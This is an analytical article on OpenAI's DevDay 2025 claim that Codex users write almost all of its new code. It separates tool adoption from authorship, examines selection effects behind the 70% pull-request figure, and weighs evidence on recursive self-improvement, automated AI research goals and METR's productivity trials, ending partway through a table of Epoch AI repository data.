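# OpenAI's DevDay 2025 claim that Codex users write almost all its new code

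## What OpenAI said about Codex at DevDay 2025

At OpenAI's third DevDay, a conference for software developers held in San Francisco on 6 October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that takes a request in ordinary language, reads source code, edits it and runs tests on the result. Altman also said that engineers who use Codex complete 70% more pull requests each week. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes to a shared codebase.

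Altman was talking about the people who use Codex, though a listener could easily think he meant Codex itself. The adoption share is the share of engineers, or of other staff, who use the tool, while the authorship share is the share of new code that the tool generates. If 95 of a firm's 100 engineers use Codex and all 100 produce the same amount of code, Codex users write 95% of the firm's code, whether Codex generates nearly every line for them or just an occasional test. Altman gave no figure for the authorship share, which a listener would need to judge how far AI had started to build AI. OpenAI announced dated goals on that subject later the same month.

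### What Codex was in October 2025

OpenAI has used the name Codex for two products. The first was a 2021 language model that turned plain English into code; OpenAI retired it in 2023, according to the article *Your Robot Dev Team*. The second is a coding agent that OpenAI released in stages during 2025. Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal on the programmer's own machine, came out in April. In May, OpenAI released a research preview (a public trial) of a version that runs on remote servers. A presenter at the launch called it "a remote software agent that can run many tasks in parallel", according to the transcript in Coconote's *Future of Software Engineering with Codex*. In September, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for this kind of work. On 6 October, the company declared Codex generally available and added a link to the workplace chat service Slack, a kit for building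 the agent into other software, and controls for company administrators.

By then people could use Codex from a terminal, a code editor, the code-hosting site GitHub or the web. During the keynote, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wondered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* whether the terminal tool, the cloud service or both had just left preview. OpenAI called all of these Codex, so a "Codex user" could be someone who used any of them.

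Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, demonstrated Codex on stage. Before the keynote, he had asked it to make a control panel operate a camera above the stage. Codex found a decades-old protocol that the camera supported, wrote the server software for it and finished in about 13 minutes. During the keynote, Huet typed one sentence asking for an Xbox game controller to steer the camera. Codex drew up a three-step plan, searched the project's files and made the changes while he talked about something else, and he then moved the camera with the controller. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines to a programmer who was already typing, whereas an agent carries out a whole job and the programmer checks the result.

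On a team, the developer then has to get the changes into the shared code. Every's *How OpenAI's Codex team uses their coding agent* describes the usual steps: the developer saves the code with an explanation (a "commit"), opens a pull request so that teammates can review it, and writes a title and summary of what changed and why. During code review, a colleague reads the changes, asks for any corrections and approves them, and someone then merges the pull request. Pull requests can range from fixing a typo to rewriting thousands of lines.

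Codex can do much of this itself. In *How Codex ran OpenAI DevDay 2025*, Kundel (2025) describes giving it scattered draft documents for new products. Codex split them up, converted the files, built the navigation and opened a pull request for the team to review. In a guide to how it uses Codex, OpenAI quotes an engineer who spent all day in meetings "and still merged 4 PRs because Codex was working in the background". Those four would presumably count as the engineer's in a weekly tally of pull requests per engineer.

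### Altman's three statements

Altman described OpenAI's own use of Codex at a product launch, right after reporting that customers were sending it ten times as many daily messages as in early August. OpenAI's *Announcing DevDay 2025* (2025) had said more than 1,500 developers would attend.

He began with the sentence about new code, then said that OpenAI's engineers "that use Codex" complete 70% more pull requests each week. He also said that Codex reviews nearly every pull request at the company, and that people get more depth from its reviews than they would expect "even from a very senior engineer".

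That order and wording come from a Coconote transcript, which was evidently machine-generated, since it renders ChatGPT as "Chachi BT". The Verge also quoted the most important sentence in its live coverage, which TechYes reposted in *Sam Altman*. The quote matches the transcript, including the word "users".

Altman did not say over what period OpenAI had measured the 70%, what the comparison group was, or who counted as a Codex user. The term could cover both an engineer who hands the agent every task and one who tried it once the month before. Altman also said that engineers at Cisco, the networking company, now get through code reviews 50% faster, but OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), the post that accompanied the keynote, gives the reduction as "up to 50%".

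### The same figures in other versions

In the post, OpenAI wrote that "nearly all engineers use Codex today, up from just over half in July", that they "merge 70% more pull requests each week", and that Codex automatically reviews almost every pull request. The post does not include the claim that Codex users write almost all of OpenAI's new code.

OpenAI staff gave more figures in a technical session on Codex at the same conference. VentureBeat reported that 92% of technical staff used Codex daily and that "those engineers" completed 70% more pull requests each week. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who watched the DevDay videos, also reported 92% but wrote that these staff completed 72% more pull requests than those "who don't use AI". Another of his posts, *OpenAI calls Codex a senior engineer*, gave the increase as 70% and daily use in July as 50%.

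Two months later, Huet repeated the numbers from memory at an online OpenAI event. He said that over 92% of technical staff used Codex, "if I recall correctly", and that engineers using it produced on average 70% more pull requests. He stressed that these were real pull requests, merged into production, "not extra noise".

| Version | Who uses Codex | What rose | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
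| Keynote, in Coconote's transcript | No share given | Pull requests completed per week, 70% | Not stated |
| OpenAI's post of the same day | Nearly all engineers | Pull requests merged per week, 70% | Not stated |
| Conference session, per VentureBeat | 92% of technical staff, daily | Pull requests completed per week, 70% | Not stated |
| Conference session, per Tunguz | 92% of technical staff, daily | Pull requests generated, 72% | Staff who do not use AI |
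| Huet in December, on OpenAI's forum | Over 92% of technical staff | Pull requests merged, 70% on average | Not stated |

Merging a pull request means accepting it into the codebase, whereas an engineer can generate one that colleagues later reject. "Technical staff" at OpenAI includes researchers as well as engineers, and using Codex daily is a stricter standard than using it at all.

Accounts of the figure differ most on the comparison group. According to Tunguz, OpenAI compared Codex users with colleagues who used no AI at all, which would exclude anyone who preferred a rival's coding tool. OpenAI's post could also mean that the same engineers were merging 70% more than before they adopted Codex, since "they" directly follows "nearly all engineers" and a mention of July. The two comparisons are open to different errors, so which one OpenAI made affects whether the 70% reflects the effect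 of Codex or differences in the engineers who chose it.

The claim about code review also changed, though less. Altman said Codex reviewed "nearly every" pull request, and in December Huet said it reviewed all of them. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025), OpenAI's own write-up of the December event, describes Codex as reviewing every internal pull request. None of these accounts describes Codex as replacing human reviewers. VentureBeat described it as catching hundreds of issues a day before the code reached a person.

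Some coverage credited Codex with work that OpenAI had attributed to its engineers. Altman said that Codex users write almost all of OpenAI's new code, not that Codex does. Tunguz based the headline "OpenAI calls Codex a senior engineer" on a remark by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. He presented the 92% and 70% figures as internal data that "backs up this claim", and went on to write that AI "owns the entire development lifecycle". But the figures measure how many engineers use Codex and how many pull requests they complete. VentureBeat wrote in a subheading that the model "drives 70% productivity gains", which treats the number of pull requests as a measure of productivity and assumes that Codex caused the increase.

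### Adoption since the conference

OpenAI has published more about adoption since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026) analysed usage records from individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own workers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026), the main result was that adoption among OpenAI employees rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%.

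The employee figures include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff as well as engineers, so 40% of employees in August is consistent with "just over half" of engineers in July. Nearly all the engineers already used Codex by October 2025, so most of the later rise must have come from other employees. The 98% figure therefore adds little to what Altman said about code. By 2026 people also used Codex to draft documents and analyse data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering and coding made up just over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with it.

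Counting as a user also takes little activity. Johnston and colleagues start with people who were active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, and count those who opened Codex at least once in that time. The calculation excludes people who used neither product.

A second measure in the same research is a better indication of how heavily people relied on Codex. It compares the shares of each group's output tokens, the small units of text a model produces, that came from Codex and from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, Codex accounted for less than 10% of its average worker's tokens through August 2025, when about 40% of employees already used it. The average engineer had moved most of their usage to Codex by December. At the time of the keynote, then, a "Codex user" may still have done much of their AI work in ChatGPT. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens of OpenAI's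 workers, compared with 63.3% for organisations and 16.5% for individuals. Token counts do not show what share of new code Codex wrote either, because an agent also uses tokens to read files, plan and explain, and engineers discard some of its code.

Johnston and colleagues do not present OpenAI as a typical workplace. Its staff know the models well, face no usage limits and share tips freely. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) described the company's own use as showing what happens once cost, access, training and buy-in are mostly no longer obstacles. At outside organisations, 17.3% of active users had opened Codex in the previous 28 days.

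The Next Web objected that every number in the paper came from OpenAI, which sells Codex and was preparing to go public, and that no independent party had verified them. It also complained that the paper did not address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex. That complaint is overstated, because the paper reports that the fastest growth coincided with an internal push to adopt the tool, with training sessions and regular feedback. The paper does not mention whether managers rewarded staff for using Codex or judged them by their use of it.

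The objection about the source of the numbers is valid, and it applies equally to the DevDay figures. The paper's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of the three professors among them worked on the study as paid contractors for the company. The paper therefore isn't outside confirmation, even though it also carries the names of Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania.

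## Why the claim was read as a step toward automated AI research

Altman did not mention research in any of his three statements about Codex. But OpenAI makes AI models, so some of the code its staff write is for training and testing new ones. If an AI system speeds up that work, better AI should arrive sooner and speed the work up again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

In recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at improving itself, so it gains more from each round than from the last. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes this from simpler self-improvement, in which gains come at a steady rate. OpenAI had listed recursive self-improvement as a danger before the Codex agent existed. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the company's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its scheme for judging the risks of new models, on an AI that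 "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". The most likely route to recursive self-improvement is automated AI research, in which AI systems choose, design, code, run and interpret the experiments that human researchers do now.

### From code to experiments

The case for linking Codex to automated AI research starts with the work AI researchers do. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional on 5 February 2026, the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball wrote that much of this work consists of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces to models, and that a great deal of it is software engineering. Ball imagined a lab with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of them looking for gains within current methods and 200 looking for new methods. Both groups write code, run experiments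 and analyse the results.

The DevDay figures are consistent with this reading. If 92% of technical staff used Codex daily, many researchers almost certainly did. But the figures don't show how much of a researcher's job the tool could take over. Pull request counts would leave out a week-long experiment whose code was never submitted as a pull request, but would include an engineer's fix to a billing page.

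The DevDay evidence is better on whether OpenAI used Codex to build its own AI products, including Codex itself. Kundel wrote that staff used it in everything they built for the conference, including the products launched there. Kundel's own uses included debugging a fine-tuning run, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. In December 2025 Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, went further, saying that "the vast majority of Codex is built by Codex".

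Codex, though, consists of a model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and context. Better harness code makes the agent more useful, but changing the model itself requires training. Embiricos's sentence could be true of the harness alone.

Recursive self-improvement requires a better agent to help produce a better successor, and the DevDay figures only suggest that this happens. A 70% rise in pull requests might bring the next model forward by months or not at all. Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026) tried to estimate the effect from release dates. OpenAI had released a much stronger Codex model less than two months after its 18 December 2025 model, when gaps of six months or a year had been common. That pace would give four major updates a year, and if AI help cut the gap to a month, the second half of a year could bring six.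 On these assumptions, improvement might soon be five to ten times faster.

The calculation depends on each release being about as large an improvement as the last, but a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. Marginal Revolution also named several things that slow progress, including human guidance, safety testing, legal approval and the cost of energy and computing power.

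The argument also depends on agents handling longer tasks, because running an experiment takes much longer than writing a function. An agent that can work for a day could start a training run, monitor it, fix a crash and compare the results with an earlier run. A month after DevDay, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that AI had progressed from software tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour. The company expected AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "soon".

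At DevDay, an engineer in the technical session recalled the Codex model working productively for more than seven hours, VentureBeat reported. This isn't comparable to OpenAI's figure of an hour, because it measures how long the model ran, and a person might have needed much more or much less time for the same job.

Better evidence that agents had moved on to experiments came from people who used them that way. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced a post by a practitioner known as xjdr, who had Codex running most of their "ablations / experiments", 16 of them in parallel. An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. The OpenAI researcher Karel D'Oosterlinck, quoted by Willison (2026), described asking Codex to read colleagues' Slack discussions, fetch their experimental code, pick out the useful changes and set up a new experiment. In that account,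 Codex also chose many of the experiment's settings, though D'Oosterlinck still decided which experiment to try.

Ball described much the same limits in current models. He wrote that they became unreliable when an experiment ran over several days, and that "they often fall down altogether" at generating interesting hypotheses. He doubted that this mattered as much as it seemed, because a brilliant researcher with many automated junior researchers could test ideas that would otherwise go untested, even if the juniors had no ideas of their own.

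The least certain part of the argument is how much faster AI would then improve. Ball started from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab finds enough efficiency gains each year to get four times as much from the same computing power. Automated researchers might raise that rate of gain by only 20%, double it, or multiply it by ten, though Ball thought a tenfold increase unlikely. Labs might also have found most of the practical gains already. And any number of automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research, who takes the prospect of an explosive speedup seriously, told Transformer that the limit on chips was "the strongest objection" to it.

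### OpenAI's dated goals

Commentators in the week of DevDay wrote about productivity, not AI research. VentureBeat described a "productivity flywheel" in which Codex helped OpenAI build its other products faster. Its examples included arcade games, the conference website and a film-making tool that staff had built in a 48-hour hackathon. Tunguz wrote that the 70% gain "compounds over time", but a tool that raises output by 70% does so once, and the gain compounds only if people use the extra output to improve the tool. People came to see a step toward automated AI research in a series of statements OpenAI made over the following months, of which Altman's sentence about new code was an early one.

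OpenAI's most explicit statement about automating AI research came three weeks after DevDay, on 28 October 2025, when Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a livestream about its plans. In a summary posted afterward, which Kellogg reproduced, Altman wrote that OpenAI had set a goal of having an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

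On the livestream, Altman had called both dates "plausible" and the two goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that, when asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and offered the 2028 goal instead. The Information called AI that can do research to improve itself a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

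Pachocki tried to discourage the comparison with people that the job titles invite. The proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", he said, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the intern goal, it defined the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under that definition, a person still picks the problem. Two months earlier, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

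OpenAI made a bolder claim about existing progress in its November 2025 post, writing that AI systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". It based this on their success in hard intellectual competitions. Contestants are given problems that somebody else has chosen and knows to be solvable, so winning is weak evidence of the ability Ball found most lacking.

### The model that helped to build itself

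On 5 February 2026, the day Ball's essay came out, OpenAI released a model it described as "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Researchers used Codex to track patterns during training and propose fixes, while engineers used it to adapt the harness and find bugs. OpenAI's account went beyond Altman's DevDay claim because it covered training a model as well as writing software.

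One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a complete piece of research, with Codex doing everything from designing the study to interpreting the result. During early testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per user instruction. Codex devised simple text-matching rules to estimate how often the model asked for clarification, how users responded and how far each task had progressed. It then coded the rules, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report with a conclusion.

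The model's test scores also improved more for operating a computer than for writing code. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 56.8%, barely above its predecessor's 56.4%. Its score rose from 64.0% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, and from 38.2% to 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a visual desktop. Running experiments requires those skills, though neither test measures research. OpenAI described a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams but did not estimate how much sooner the model was ready as a result.

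Frank Landymore wrote in the Futurism article *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims* that the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which was "hardly a sign of humankind's immediate obsolescence". A month earlier, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had said that AI wrote "pretty much" all of the company's code. Landymore called this "still far removed" from AI models building new ones completely autonomously. OpenAI's own examples fit his description of a model helping human coders, since a member of staff set the job or acted on the result in nearly all of them.

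Ball published Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* a week after the release. He quoted a later passage of OpenAI's announcement, on how Codex was speeding up the company's research, and reached a different conclusion from Landymore, whom he did not mention. He called this "the early stages" and wrote that automated AI research was "already happening to some extent". His argument requires only that AI do a growing share of the work, not that the model work alone. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* makes this point more directly, describing the recursion as a process involving a whole system of specialised tools and the researchers who coordinate them, rather than a single machine rewriting itself.

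That answers Landymore on what counts as recursion, but Ball left open how fast the process runs. At the low end, he expected noticeably better models every month or two, compared with every three or four months at the time. At the high end, he saw an "intelligence explosion" that reaches superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. He thought something in between was most likely.

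A reader from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, then added a caution beneath the essay. The reader expected an intelligence explosion but estimated that the overall speedup from AI was still less than 50%, because AI could do some parts of research but was "not even close" to doing all of it. The reader therefore largely agreed with Landymore about the situation in February 2026.

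### The forecast for 2027

Over the next nine months the group came to expect automated research much sooner. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead began to base forecasts on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They subtract one from the uplift and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. An uplift of 1.2, for example, leaves a remainder of 0.2, and two doublings would bring the uplift to 1.8. They then project this growth forward to the "Automated Coder" milestone, when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

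The group's current forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, covers research as a whole. It defines the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Everyone in the group now thinks this will likely happen in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029.

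Lifland and colleagues' main reason was an estimate by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derived a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI, which fits a multiplicative calculation, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%.

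They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gave a date in the second half of 2027. Projecting staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, though such reports may overstate it. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7, gave a median date of February 2027.

All this depends heavily on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the figure were 1.3 and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the speedup would be about 1.2, well within what the group's member had called "modest" in February.

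Although the 1.7 resembles Altman's 70%, it estimates the pace of all AI progress at Anthropic, while his figure counted pull requests per engineer at OpenAI. Lifland and colleagues call an overall speedup of 1.7 "a much bigger deal" than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which does not grow when staff work faster, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips would probably need a far larger rise in productivity to progress 1.7 times as fast.

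## Who wrote the code, and what the 70% figure compares

Altman's figures are evidence that AI had begun to build AI only if Codex wrote a large share of OpenAI's code and caused the extra pull requests, and he didn't say that it did either. As two invented examples show, everything he said could be true at a company where Codex wrote a fifth of the code and raised its users' output by a fifth.

### Adoption and authorship

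Suppose OpenAI's engineers add 1,000 lines of code in a day, and Codex users account for 950 of them. If Codex writes 20% of the users' lines, it has written 190 lines, or 19% of the total. Altman's claim would still be true, because Codex users produced 95% of the code. Once every engineer uses Codex, Codex users write all the code by definition, however little of it Codex writes.

Even a direct claim about authorship can be ambiguous. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed it to "many teams". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined the claim in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He had no figures for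 OpenAI, but Altman's statement raises the same problems of definition.

Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of the lines merged into codebases that other Anthropic employees might use or that the company might deploy, with only a minority of teams near 90%. He based this on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He thought the share would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once and never merges. He wanted Anthropic to publish its own figure with an exact method, for instance in the technical document that accompanies a new model.

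He also guessed that if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so people generate much more of it, which raises AI's share of the total but adds little of use. Staff at an AI company may also use the tool more than they need to, because they want to learn it or test their own product.

A commenter on the Redwood Research post disagreed, arguing that if the 90% covers only code that engineers commit to shared repositories, a gain that small would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had dropped sharply. The commenter reasoned that developers at good organisations are responsible for the code in their pull requests, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold.

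The reply is a good answer to the worry about bad code, but a weaker one for sound code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Greenblatt's definition includes such code, and his example was web pages for viewing experiment results. The share of lines is also a poor guide to the share of work. If the 10% that people still write used to take up half their time, a tool that wrote the other 90% instantly and without errors would only double their speed.

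### Users and non-users

The 70% figure may partly reflect a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from who joined each group rather than from the tool. Suppose engineers who use Codex merge 17 pull requests a week and those who don't merge 10, a gap of 70%. If the users were already merging 14 a week before they had Codex, they have gained only three, or about 21%, and the other four pull requests in the gap were there before they started using the tool.

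A gap like this is plausible at OpenAI, since engineers who write code all day have more reason to try a coding agent than people who mostly manage teams, and they also merge more pull requests. If instead some of the most prolific programmers preferred to work by hand, the 70% could understate Codex's effect. Settling this would require figures for each group's output before Codex, which Altman did not give.

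High adoption makes the comparison worse because people who still avoid a tool that nearly all their colleagues use probably have unusual jobs or habits. If 92% of technical staff use Codex daily, a department of 100 people has eight non-users. Suppose six of them merge 12 pull requests a week and the other two, who are managers, merge four each. The eight then average 10, and if users average 17, their lead is 70%. Without the two managers, the non-users' average rises to 12 and the lead falls to 42%. OpenAI has more than 100 technical staff, so two people would affect the average less there, but a larger group would not remove the bias. The two groups would have been easier to compare in July, when just over half of engineers used Codex.

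If OpenAI instead compared the same engineers before and after they adopted Codex, lasting differences between people wouldn't affect the result, but other changes between July and October still could. For example, staff came back from summer holidays, many were rushing to finish products for DevDay, and new employees learned their way around the code. Teams may also have started splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

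Arithmetic also counts against one version of this reading, in which the average across all engineers rose 70% between July and October solely because Codex spread. Half of them already used it in July, so if non-users merged 10 pull requests a week, users would have to merge about 57. The average would then rise from about 33 to 57 as the other half adopted it. If Codex had multiplied everyone's output more than fivefold, Altman could have announced a much larger figure than 70%, so a rise of that size in the average would need other causes too, such as improvements to Codex itself.

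A better test would measure how much output changed among engineers who adopted Codex in, say, August, and subtract the change over the same weeks among colleagues who had not yet adopted it. That would remove the effects of lasting differences between people and of any company-wide rush before a deadline. It would still assume that, without Codex, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount.

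### What a pull request measures

Even a fair comparison would count pull requests, which have no fixed size or value. An engineer who used to submit a feature and its tests together can submit them separately and double the count with the same code. Romain Huet said OpenAI's extra pull requests were merged into production, so they don't include work that colleagues rejected, but they could still be smaller or less important.

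The number of pull requests an engineer merges is a loose measure of how much work they did. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who left all his coding to an agent, reported merging 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next. An OpenAI team that also left all its coding to an agent averaged 3.5 per engineer per day. Cherny's counts were about seven times that average, but few people would conclude that he did seven times as much work.

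*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, makes this objection to Anthropic's figures for merged pull requests, which it classes as output volume rather than productivity in the strict sense. It also cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. If OpenAI followed the same pattern, some of its 70% increase would have gone into checking and repairing the additional code. Altman gave no figures for bugs or incidents.

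### METR's trials

Random assignment deals with the selection effect, and timing tasks defined in advance deals with the problem of counting. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did both in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, whose estimates of AI progress fed into the forecasts for 2027. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

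Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. When AI was allowed, they also wrote 47% more lines of code relative to how long they had expected a task to take. A company that measured output by counting lines would therefore have recorded a large improvement, even though the work was slower.

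The result is dated, because the developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came before GPT-5-Codex. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines, with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to newer models, or to small or unfamiliar projects. But the developers' poor judgment of their own speed is still relevant to OpenAI, because company claims about AI often rest on staff saying how much faster they feel.

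METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But in February 2026, METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal and said it would redesign the study.

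A selection effect again distorted the results, and this time it probably hid gains. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

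METR thought its raw estimates were likely a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could not say how much more. Its ideas for a replacement study included shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers do not choose, and assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This last design would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. OpenAI would face the same difficulty if it tested Codex now, since nearly all its engineers depend on Codex.

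### Authorship after DevDay

In 2026 people at OpenAI began to talk about how much of the code AI wrote. The best-known figure came from the company's president, Greg Brockman. Many readers saw it in the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). He was speaking at an event for startup founders, which Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates to 20 April. According to the transcript in *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that during December agentic coding tools had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code".

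By "your" he meant programmers in general. The interviewer had asked how founders should build companies while models keep improving, and asked about OpenAI's own use of Codex only afterwards. Earlier that month Brockman had used the same two percentages for something else, when he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that new models had gone from doing about 20% "of your tasks" to about 80%. The numbers look like a rough description of a big change, and they don't measure OpenAI's code. In Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, an interviewer did ask how much of that code AI writes, and Brockman answered that "it's hard to know what percent is not". This suggests a very high share by April 2026, although The Next Web pointed out that it could also mean AI had some part in most of the code without writing most of the lines.

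The December date he gave may be more useful than the percentages. If tools were writing about 20% of a typical user's code before December, and OpenAI's engineers were typical, then Codex wrote about a fifth of the company's code when Altman spoke in October. OpenAI's engineers were probably ahead of most programmers in using these tools, so the share may have been higher. But the average engineer there moved most of their AI use to Codex only by December, which fits a change after DevDay.

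Individual engineers soon claimed more than 80%. In January 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, Roon, as saying "100%, I don't write code anymore." Cherny also claimed 100% for himself and nearly as much for the rest of Anthropic, but a company spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. Cherny leads Claude Code, so the people around him were probably among its heaviest users. Roon's answer may be just as unrepresentative of OpenAI, but there was no company figure to compare it with.

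The most detailed account from inside OpenAI covers a single team. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes building an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, more than a month before DevDay. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work had grown from three to seven, and hundreds of OpenAI staff had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

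So Codex was already writing 100% of the code for at least one OpenAI project when Altman gave his keynote. But the team had banned handwritten code to find out what engineers would need to build around an agent that did everything. The outside commentary *Harness Engineering* calls the rule a "forcing function". The project also started from nothing, so Codex didn't have to work with the kind of old and complicated code that had slowed METR's developers.

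The arrangement had drawbacks that a count of lines doesn't show. Early progress was slower than the team expected because Codex lacked the tools and instructions it needed. The engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they had Codex do much of it. People could review pull requests but did not have to. The team sometimes had Codex rewrite parts of public libraries because that was easier than working around them, which added code that a human team would probably have imported. The tenfold saving also rests on an estimate of how long this code would have taken to write by hand, and a team without Codex might have built a much smaller program. Lopopolo cautioned that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and structure.

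### The Codex repository

OpenAI develops part of Codex in public, so outsiders can study that code without relying on the company's statistics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examined 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026. It focused on 41 core contributors, identified by their permission to change the repository directly.

Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's description and a sample of its changes. Each model then estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code but had no AI tools would need to produce the same result. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided it evenly among the days on which the contributor had saved work for that pull request. It calls the total hours for one person on one day a contributor-day. If the total exceeds 24 hours, the person submitted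 more than an experienced engineer could write by hand in a day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours of work or more (90% interval) | 24 hours of work or more (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
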